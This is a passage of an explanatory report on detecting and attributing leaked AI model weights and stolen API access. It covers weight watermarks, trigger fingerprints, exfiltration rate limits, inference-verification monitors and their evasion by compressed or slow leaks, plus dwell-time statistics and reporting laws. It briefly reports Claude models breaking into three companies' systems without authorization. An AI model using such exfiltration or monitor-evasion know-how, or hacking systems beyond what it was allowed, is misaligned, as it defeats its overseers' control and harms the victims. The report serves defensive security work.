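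Recognizing a model and identifying who leaked it are separate problems. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes model ownership, recipient identification and survival under modification, and notes that tracing a recipient requires an identifier for each copy. Four kinds of test are available:

| Method | What the tester needs | Can it tell customers' copies apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark written into the weights | The suspect's weights | Yes, if each copy has its own mark |
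| Secret questions with set answers | Only the suspect's answers | Yes, if each copy has its own set of questions |
| Features that arise in training | The weights for some tests, only answers for others | No, because every copy has the same features |
| Output watermark trained into the weights | Only the suspect's answers | In principle, if the developer trains each copy with a separate key |

The names of these methods vary. Liu and colleagues found that some researchers call secret questions a fingerprint and others call them a watermark.

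### Marks written into the weights

A developer can hide a message in a model by changing many weights very slightly. In a simple version, a secret key selects R weights and gives each a sign, s, of +1 or −1. To store a 1, the developer adds a small amount, a, to the weights with a plus sign and subtracts it from those with a minus sign. To store a 0, the developer does the opposite. Anyone with the key can read the bit from the sign of this sum:

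s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_R w_R

In unmarked weights, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and leave random noise of about σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and R is the number of weights used for each bit. The mark changes each of those weights by a, which adds a × R to the total. If a is 6σ/√R, the mark is six times as large as the noise, and the reader would misread a bit only about once in a billion times. With a million weights per bit, each weight changes by 0.6% of σ.

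Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, embedded a 128-bit message at this strength, recording the time and the data center or server where the copy was running. If the weights later turned up elsewhere, the lab could learn when and where they were stolen. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) with 1.2 million tokens, the researchers could still read the whole message without error.

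They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Their fine-tuning was also much lighter than what they expect from a thief, who would compress the weights to get them out faster and then retrain the model to repair the damage. In their own compression experiments, that retraining used between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, at least 40 times as many as in the test of the mark, so a mark that survived the test might still be lost in a real theft.

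The same technique can identify which customer a copy came from if the developer writes a different message into each one. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate key for each user and a watermark designed to keep working when several users combine their copies. But the developer can read these marks only if it has the file, as in the Miqu case. It can't read them if a thief keeps the file and sells access to the model, because it then sees only the model's answers.

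### Secret questions with set answers

A developer can train a model to give specific, unusual answers to a few secret questions, called triggers. To test whether a chatbot runs on a copy of that model, the developer asks it those questions and counts how many of the trained answers it gives.

A handful of matches can be very strong evidence. Suppose there are ten triggers, and an unrelated model gives the set answer to each once in 1,000 times. The chance of exactly five matches is:

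252 × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁵ = 0.00000000000025

The 252 is the number of ways to choose five triggers from ten. The chance of at least five matches is about 2.5 in 10 trillion, because six or more matches are too unlikely to change the result much. Even if the developer tested a million unrelated models, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 4 million.

That result depends on the set answers being hard to guess. If an unrelated model had a one in ten chance of matching each trigger, it would match five or more of the ten about once in 600 tries. The calculation also assumes that matches are independent. If someone published the triggers with their answers and another developer trained on that page, that developer's model might match all ten without being a copy.

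*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two trigger methods, IF-SFT and Chain&Hash, with its own method, which removes answers from the model instead of adding them. ForgetMark selects 100 questions that the model answers confidently and trains the model to stop giving those answers. The tester then counts how many of the original answers are missing.

The researchers also merged marked models with an unmarked one. Merging blends the weights of two models, usually to combine their skills, and can dilute a fingerprint. The table shows the share of questions that still gave the expected result after two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, were merged using one common method.

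| Share of the marked model | IF-SFT | Chain&Hash | ForgetMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

With another way of merging, ForgetMark's rate stayed at 100% even when the marked model made up only a tenth of the mixture. Fine-tuning was more damaging. Measured from the model's answers alone, the rate fell to 82% after 1,000 training steps, 55% after 5,000 and 18% after 20,000.

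Whether 18% is still useful depends on how often unrelated models miss the same answers. If they miss 1 in 100, then 18 missing answers out of 100 are overwhelming evidence. If they miss 15 in 100, an unrelated model would miss 18 or more about one time in four. The researchers set their thresholds so that the unrelated models they tried produced almost no false matches. But a missing ordinary answer still seems weaker evidence than the presence of an odd one, because a weak model, or one that refuses many questions, would miss many answers without being a copy.

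### When customers combine their copies

Triggers can also identify which customer a copy came from. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a developer that gives its weights to several companies and puts a different set of triggers in each copy. Two companies might combine their copies to weaken the triggers that only one of them has. To counter this, the paper proposes assigning each trigger to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of companies will share some triggers.

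For example, suppose a developer has 100 triggers and puts each one into each copy with a probability of one half. If one company leaks its copy, about 50 triggers will work, and the chance that another company's copy contains all 50 is about 1 in a quadrillion. If several companies combine their copies and only the triggers they share survive, the evidence gets weaker:

| Companies that combine copies | Triggers left | Chance that a given innocent company has them all |
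|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in a quadrillion |
| 2 | 25 | 1 in 34 million |
| 3 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 |

With three leakers and 100 innocent companies, the chance of at least one false match is about 2.4%, which is too high for an accusation that could end a contract. More triggers would solve this. According to the paper, security against such groups of leakers requires an average of 500 or more triggers per copy.

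### Features that arise in training

A developer has to add marks and triggers before a leak. Other tests use features that a model acquires in ordinary training, so they also work on a model that leaked without marks or triggers.

Such features can produce false matches. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines REEF, an older test that feeds the same 200 texts to two models and compares the numbers they compute internally. A score near 1 suggests that one model came from the other, and a score below 0.5 suggests that they are unrelated. The paper reports that REEF's formula returned 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. Each text had 8,192 numbers, enough that within each set every text resembled itself far more than it resembled any other text. The formula counted this shared pattern as agreement between the two sets.

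Correcting the formula reduced the score for random numbers to 0.001, but seven separately trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, so the test would have classified every pair as related. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored higher against a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than against its own chat version (0.674). Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways.

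Tang and colleagues therefore measure how a model's internal numbers change from one layer to the next. They report that this distinguishes related from unrelated models, even after fine-tuning, quantization, merging and pruning (deleting some of the weights). The tester needs the suspect model's weights to see these numbers.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, need only the suspect's answers. Their method works as follows:

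1. Ask the original model a multiple-choice question with four options and record its answer.
2. Choose a different option that the model would be very unlikely to pick.
3. Search for extra text that makes the model pick that option when someone adds it to the question.
4. Put many such questions to the suspect and count how often it picks the chosen options.

Even after fine-tuning, a copy will usually switch to the same wrong answer as the original, while an unrelated model is less likely to. The researchers scored the method by how often it ranks a model derived from the original above an unrelated one, with 1 as a perfect score. It averaged 0.986 across four model families, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 for three older methods. It scored 1 on three of the families, so it must have scored about 0.94 on the fourth. In that family, an unrelated model would rank above a derived one in roughly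 one of every 18 comparisons.

A single match is weak evidence because an unrelated model guessing among four options has a one-in-four chance of picking the same one. Over 40 questions, it would match about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 30 matches would be hard to explain by guessing. However, the extra text can also push unrelated models toward the same option. The researchers found that this could happen more often as they made the push stronger, so they stop the search before the push becomes too strong.

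Tests of this kind cannot show which customer leaked a copy, and they may not even identify the right developer. Mistral trained Miqu, the leaked model, from Llama 2, so a test for inherited features might have matched Miqu to Meta's model.

Similar answers are weaker evidence still, because distillation or shared training data could produce them. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes another way to recognize a model from its answers, cautions that a claim about copied weights needs evidence beyond similar responses. A false accusation is most likely when the true source isn't among the models the tester compared. The users who matched Miqu to Mistral Medium were right about the company but may have been wrong about the model, since Mensch confirmed only that Miqu was an old Mistral model.

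### An output watermark trained into the weights

SynthID-Text's watermark disappears when someone runs the weights with different software. A developer can avoid this by training the model itself to favor tokens on a secret "green" list. In a version that Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues published in 2026, the model favored green tokens only in one area, such as when writing French. To check a suspect model, the tester asks it many questions in French and counts the green tokens in its answers.

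Gloaguen and colleagues reported that this hardly affected the model's abilities. In October 2026, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found serious damage:

| Measure, in French | Before marking | After marking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on benchmark questions | 64% | 61% |
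| Story quality, scored out of 10 by GPT-5 | 7.76 | 3.73 |
| Perplexity of stories (lower is better) | 4.63 | 28.27 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The earlier paper reported a figure under that name, but its code computed the average uncertainty of the model's own next-token predictions. The paper's accuracy tests also missed the problem, because a model can pick the right option on a benchmark and still write badly, which French-speaking customers would probably have noticed.

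Halving the mark's strength still left perplexity at more than double that of the unmarked model, and at a quarter of the original strength the mark was too faint to detect reliably.

Hwang and colleagues argue that the earlier method used a much denser mark than it needed. A watermark for documents has to be detectable in one short text, but someone testing a model can combine many answers. Suppose a quarter of tokens are green by chance and the tester requires a z-score of 4. A single 200-token answer would need to be about 37% green, while a thousand such answers combined would need to be only 25.4% green, if they contained no repeated phrases.

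The researchers therefore favored a green token only when it was already nearly as likely as the model's top token. Two of the better settings raised perplexity by just 2% and 4%. The researchers counted a setting as successful only if its average z-score stayed above 4 under every change they tried, including quantization, pruning half the weights and further training in French. Those changes did not include merging, which erased some of the trigger fingerprints in the *ForgetMark* experiments.

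A developer could identify customers by training each copy with a different key. This requires a separate training run for every customer, whereas writing a new message into the weights takes a fraction of a second. The extra training might be acceptable for a few early-access customers.

### Limits on outgoing data

None of these tests works if a thief runs the copy privately and publishes nothing, so the developer has to detect the act of copying. It can plant decoys near the weights and monitor how much data leaves its systems, because the weights of a large model take up far more space than a key or a document.

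In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic called these controls preliminary, and expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to copy a model before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. To introduce the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data normally leaves its systems, which helps it recognize anything unusual.

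Such limits protect only the developer's own computers. They would not have helped Mistral, because its customer already had the file.

Compression also weakens them. Brown and colleagues imagined an intruder who controls a server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers to accounts the intruder has created. They estimated the time this would take as:

days = compressed size of the model / (data sent to those accounts per day × share that can carry hidden data)

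Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights and an intruder with 200,000 accounts, who can use a tenth of the data sent to them. They assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day. Their figures give the following results:

| What each account receives per day | Size of copy | Days needed | Chance that the defender notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | Full | 6,000 | 99.8% |
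| 10 pages of text | Compressed 32 times | 188 | 17% |
| 10 pages of text and an image | Full | 118 | 11% |
| 10 pages of text and an image | Compressed 32 times | 3.7 | 0.4% |

The daily chance of detection is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If it were 2%, the defender would notice the 188-day theft about 98% of the time, but the 3.7-day theft only 7% of the time. Better monitoring therefore helps most when limits on outgoing data have slowed the thief.

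The compressed rows may be too favorable to the thief. Compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 14 and retraining it on 1 billion tokens reduced its score on a general knowledge test from 56.5% to 54.9%. But the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after it was compressed by a factor of about 10 and retrained on only 50 million tokens. The researchers found signs that larger models are easier to compress, though they did not fully test the abilities of the largest one.

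### Checking answers for hidden weights

A provider can check a model's outputs for hidden data by rerunning some requests on a trusted server. With the same weights and random seed, the server should produce almost the same tokens. An intruder who changes tokens to carry hidden data will cause extra mismatches.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check. The provider logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate server reruns a random sample of the requests. Even uncompromised servers produce a few mismatches, because computers round numbers differently depending on the order of their calculations. These mismatches usually occur when two tokens were almost tied, so the check looks for tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain.

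In a test on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity available for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. However, the paper gives two different false positive rates for this result, below 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its list of contributions. Per million honest tokens checked, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false flags and the second about 100.

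The check also assumes that the intruder cannot control the trusted server, alter the logs or predict which requests the server will repeat. The weights must also have no other way out, so the check would not detect a thief who carries away a disk.

A patient intruder could change so few tokens that no single answer looked suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed this by combining evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each answer:

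new total = old total × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the total by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. If half the answers were suspicious, the total would typically pass 200 after 10 or 11 answers.

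The monitor raises an alarm at 200. Jean Ville's 1939 theorem limits the chance that honest traffic ever reaches this level to 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 for a bad estimate of q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The cumulative-sum test in the METR example has no such limit and will eventually raise a false alarm on any honest account.

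The researchers tested the monitor on four open models, simulating 1,000 streams of up to 250 answers for each model. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor detected every leak, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. The simulations reused a limited set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be. The researchers also tested the rule from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This method missed all of these leaks and flagged every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine flags over time, so the comparison mainly shows that a provider shouldn't act on a single token.

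An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens where a mismatch would look like a rounding error. The monitor still caught the faster leaks from two of the models. On the other two, whose honest answers contained more large mismatches, it caught almost none within 250 answers. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the traffic resembles the traffic used to estimate q, so the provider may have to measure q again after changing its software.

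The leaks that escaped detection were very slow. On the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the fastest carried about 0.03 bits per token. At 16 bits per weight, copying the whole model would take about 16 trillion tokens, or 43 years at a billion tokens a day. Compressing the weights 16 times would cut that to less than three years, but the model would probably be out of date by then. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, however, that such a leak could carry small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, which an intruder could hide in a few long answers.

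## Mandiant's dwell-time figures: how soon a lab could know

No AI lab appears to publish how long unauthorized use of its models typically goes unnoticed. The nearest substitute is data from companies that investigate computer break-ins of every kind. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median dwell time, meaning the time from intrusion to detection, was 14 days in the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

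Mandiant's published percentages imply a caseload of about 412 cases, though it describes the caseload as more than 500,000 hours of work. It gives the share of cases in each of 17 industry groups, mostly to a tenth of a percent, and all 17 shares match whole numbers of cases out of 412, from one (0.2%) to 70 (17%). The dwell-time shares fit the same total.

If the 412 cases were a random sample, the true median could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 18 days, so the rise since 2024 may be chance. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. Kutscher (2026) suggests in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers have become better at evading defenses. Either explanation could be right, but three days is a small change in a series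 that began at 416 days in 2011.

### Who noticed the intrusion

Organizations found 52% of the intrusions themselves. In another 34% of cases, an outsider such as the police or a security company told them. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

| Who revealed the intrusion | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's own staff or systems | 52% | 9 days |
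| An outsider | 34% | 25 days |
| The attackers | 14% | 7 days |

Mandiant's text gives a dwell time of 25 days for cases where an outside party notified the victim, while its chart gives 26. Both are more than double the 11 days reported for 2024. That increase is harder to dismiss as chance than the change in the overall median.

The nine-day median covers only the 52% of intrusions that companies found themselves, so it doesn't show that a company with its own monitoring will typically find an intruder within nine days. By day 9, the victims' own monitoring had caught only about a quarter (half of 52%) of all the intrusions. It had still missed many of the others when an outsider reported them weeks later.

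### Fitting a curve to the cases

The cases also vary widely around the median. In Mandiant's breakdown, 41.5% lasted a week or less, 20.1% lasted 8 to 30 days, 26.7% lasted from 31 days to six months, and nearly 12% lasted longer. If every case fell at the midpoint of its range, the average would be about 116 days, more than eight times the median. More than half of that average comes from the 6% of cases that lasted over a year.

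To estimate the chance of detection by a particular day, the bands need a smooth curve. A lognormal curve is a common choice for waiting times that are usually short but occasionally very long. It assumes that the logarithm of the dwell time follows a bell curve:

share detected by day t = Φ((ln t − ln 14) / 2.2)

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given z-score. The median is Mandiant's 14 days. A spread of 2.2 fits the bands best, and it means about two-thirds of intrusions last within a factor of 9 of the median, or from 1.6 to 126 days.

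| Time since the intrusion began | Detected, in Mandiant's cases | Detected, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Not published | 12% |
| 7 days | 41.5% | 38% |
| 30 days | 61.6% | 64% |
| 122 days | Not published | 84% |
| 6 months | 88.3% | 88% |
| 1 year | 93.9% | 93% |

The curve stays within four percentage points of the published figures. It is slightly low for the first week, so the true share for day 1 may be somewhat above 12%. The 12% is also the least reliable figure in the table, because Mandiant publishes nothing for periods shorter than a week, so it is an extrapolation.

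### A second series with a much shorter median

The security company Sophos publishes a similar series with much lower numbers. Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks* (2025) gives Sophos's definition of dwell time, which is essentially the same as Mandiant's. Sophos's median dwell time for 2024 was two days, down from four the year before.

But the median fell mainly because Sophos began including customers of its managed detection service, whose systems it already monitors. SC Media's *MDR vs IR* reports that the median for these customers was one day, compared with seven for victims who called Sophos in after an incident. Adding many quickly detected cases lowers the overall median even if no one is detecting intrusions faster than before.

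The median dwell time Sophos reported for 2025 was three days, according to ThisDay's *Sophos Report* (2026). ThisDay calls this a decline, although the 2024 median was two days.

Mandiant's cases probably last longer because it investigates more espionage and its figures are not dominated by customers under constant monitoring. For an AI lab, the gap between one day and seven is more useful than either company's overall median, because it suggests that continuous monitoring finds intrusions much sooner, though companies that pay for it may also be better protected in other ways. A large lab presumably watches its own network at least as closely as Sophos watches its customers, but the evaluators and contractors it issues keys to may not watch theirs as closely.

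### Detection is not containment

Both series measure time only until detection, but misuse can continue long after that. If a lab took seven weeks after detection to contain a leak, as Microsoft did with its customers' stolen keys, cutting the dwell time from 14 days to 7 would shorten the misuse by only about a ninth.

In some intrusions, one group breaks in and hands the access to another. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this happened in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. Over the same period, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. A defender who detects the first group within a day will usually be too late to prevent the hand-off and also has to look for the second group.

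### Intrusions that nobody finds

Dwell-time data can include only intrusions that were eventually discovered, so the median is too low by an amount that depends on how many are never discovered. Suppose a fifth of all intrusions are never discovered and the rest follow the curve. Half of all intrusions would then be detected only when 62.5% of the discoverable ones had been (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The curve reaches 62.5% on day 28, twice the published median. If two-fifths were never discovered, detecting half of all intrusions would take about 118 days. If more than half were never discovered, there would be no median, because detections would never reach half of all intrusions.

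Nobody knows the real share, but it is probably higher for espionage than for ransomware, since a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid.

Ransom notes distort Mandiant's figures only slightly in the same direction, although they reveal intrusions that victims might otherwise have missed for months. About half of the cases that attackers announced had lasted a week or less. Leaving out all the cases that attackers announced would reduce the share detected within a week from 41.5% to roughly 40%. Mandiant's figure for cases without ransomware is 40.5%.

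Median dwell time can also fall without any improvement in defense. If extortionists finish in five days instead of ten and then send a ransom note, dwell time falls even though the victim noticed nothing before the note arrived. AI may shorten dwell time in this way, because it speeds up attacks. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and its data end before the AI-run attacks of 2026.

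Missing logs can also shorten the measured dwell time, because investigators count from the first evidence of malicious activity and that evidence may no longer exist. Intrusions using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organizations commonly keep logs for 90 days. If no other evidence survives from the first ten months of such an intrusion, an investigator can confirm only the last three months.

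In Mandiant's data, 38% of intrusions went undetected for more than 30 days. If misuse of leaked model access followed the same pattern, a lab that deletes text after 30 days would have lost the earliest prompts in 38% of cases by the time it detected the misuse, although it would still have its billing records.

### Why a valid key is different

Someone who breaks into a company's network usually has to do several unusual things, such as installing software, searching for passwords and moving from one machine to another, and each of these might set off an alarm. Someone with a stolen API key only has to send requests, as the key's legitimate users do.

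On the other hand, an intruder can go unnoticed in a network for a year, while use of a stolen key appears in the provider's logs and usually on a bill. Heavy use of a stolen key may therefore be detected sooner than a typical network intrusion, and light use much later.

Mandiant identified stolen credentials as the way in for 9% of its 2025 cases, down from 16% in 2024. In such cases, the first sign of the intruder is typically a login with a valid password. The median dwell time for these cases would be a better guide to how long stolen keys go unnoticed than the overall median, but Mandiant doesn't publish it. It breaks down its medians only by who revealed the intrusion and for a few kinds of attack.

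The North Korean IT workers are a closer match for a contractor who shares a login. They use credentials the company issued, often do the work it hired them for, and don't need to install malware. Several went undetected for more than a year. Mandiant also found criminals bribing contractors for their credentials. 122 days therefore seems a more realistic starting point than 14 for quiet misuse of legitimate access.

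The comparison isn't exact, because an IT worker wants to keep a salary for as long as possible, while someone who borrows a login to try an unreleased model may lose interest or tell a friend. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview had access for two weeks before a tip exposed them. If the time to detection without a tip had a median of 122 days and the same spread, Anthropic would have had about a 16% chance of finding them within those two weeks.

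### What the delay allows

The next table compares three cases, with median dwell times of one day (Sophos's monitored customers), 14 days (all of Mandiant's cases) and 122 days (espionage and IT workers). All three use the spread of 2.2, which is an assumption for the first and last. The final column multiplies each median by the METR thief's average use of about $28,600 a day.

| Median dwell time | Detected by day 1 | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 122 | Use before detection, at the median |
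|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 81% | 94% | 99% | $29,000 |
| 14 days | 12% | 38% | 64% | 84% | $400,000 |
| 122 days | 1% | 10% | 26% | 50% | $3.5 million |

The last figure is probably too high for a real theft. Almost all account holders would notice $28,600 of usage a day over four months, even with free credits. Anyone who wants to stay undetected that long will probably use far less, as the Mythos outsiders did.

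Cost is also a poor measure of how much harm a thief can do. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168 per run. At that price, one day's spending at the METR rate would pay for about 170 runs, and 14 days' spending would pay for nearly 2,400.

Those runs would not all succeed. The institute switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A thief with an ordinary key would face the safeguards, and most real targets have defenders. But even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, 170 attempts a day would produce one or two break-ins. A lab that detects the theft within a day, which Mandiant's data suggest is unusual, could still be too late for some victims.

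### Stolen weights

Mandiant's figures apply more directly to theft of weights, because the thief usually has to break into a network to reach the weights. The important comparison is between the time to detection and the time the thief needs to copy the files.

Attackers can gain a strong position within hours. In the Sophos data for 2024, they first tried to breach Active Directory, which controls logins in most Windows networks, a median of 11 hours after their first action, and they often succeeded. On the curve with a 14-day median, only about 6% of intrusions are detected within 11 hours.

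Suppose an intruder starts copying a one-terabyte model immediately and needs one day. The chance that the lab notices before the copying finishes is 12% on the 14-day curve and 1% on the 122-day curve. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that checking a model's answers for hidden data could stretch such a theft from about one day to more than 200. At 200 days, the chances rise to 89% and 59%, even if the lab gets no better at detecting intruders, because its existing monitoring has more time to find them.

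These percentages probably understate a lab's chances in one respect, since a lab should watch its weights more closely than an ordinary company watches its files. But they probably also overstate those chances, because the people most likely to steal weights may be more skilled than most of the attackers Mandiant encounters, and because neither curve includes thefts that nobody ever discovers.

### How quickly Anthropic noticed Cathedral

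Evidence about AI labs' monitoring is scarce. Some emerged on October 26, 2026, when the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the test as part of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which allows outsiders to look for and report flaws. The agents exploited other companies' business software. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

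Yildirim (2026) notes in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that one of Cathedral's four founders is Marko Elez, who had exposed an xAI key on GitHub the year before.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had shut off the access "the same day" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

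This does not establish a dwell time to compare with the 14 days, because neither company has said publicly when the agents got in or when the monitoring flagged them. "The same day" could mean the day of the flag or the day of Cathedral's report. The word "some" also implies that other activity went unnoticed.

It is unclear whether the monitoring flagged the successful intrusion. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into its software directly. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the "under 12 hours" in Cathedral's account covers only the successful search, not these earlier attempts. The monitoring may have caught the failed attacks instead. If it caught the agents within 12 hours of their getting in, Anthropic was quicker than about 93% of the victims on the 14-day curve.

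The two companies also dispute how much Cathedral disclosed. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not reporting all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, its logs presumably contain activity that Cathedral never mentioned, which would suggest that Anthropic can reconstruct an intrusion afterwards. But Cathedral had to report its findings to get credit for them, and a spy would have kept quiet. The incident provides no evidence of how long Anthropic would have taken to find and remove every route in without such a report.

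In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this in a review prompted by a similar incident at OpenAI. Nobody had stolen access to the models, so these were not leaks, but they suggest that a lab can hold records of serious misuse and not recognize it until somebody has a reason to look.

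### When the reporting clock starts

Deadlines in incident-reporting laws generally start when the company learns of the incident, so these laws don't limit how long an incident can go undetected. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. A lab that took 122 days to notice a theft and another 15 to report it would meet the deadline, even though the authorities would learn of the theft more than four months after it began.

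The California law also covers very little leaked access. Developers must report unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. A stolen API key does not expose the weights, so a developer would have to report its misuse only if it caused catastrophic harm or qualified in some other way, and the theft from METR fell far short of that.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, goes further for stolen weights. It calls for developers of the most capable models to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if no one has been hurt. It is less clear whether a stolen key would count. A key to an unreleased model might, but a customer's ordinary key probably would not.

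More general rules have the same gap. The EU's data protection law, adopted in 2016, gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after they become aware of it. This would apply if a stolen login exposed other people's conversations, but not if the thief only ran the model. A US securities rule from 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after they decide it is material to investors, which can be later than when they discover it. A theft of $600,000 would hardly be material to a large AI company.

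Requiring labs to report faster would therefore do little to shorten long dwell times. It would be more useful to make them report significant misuse of stolen keys and shared logins at all, with the dates when the misuse began, when the lab detected it and when the access stopped working. A regulator could publish the intervals between those dates without naming customers, and labs would no longer have to estimate their own detection times from break-ins at banks and hospitals.
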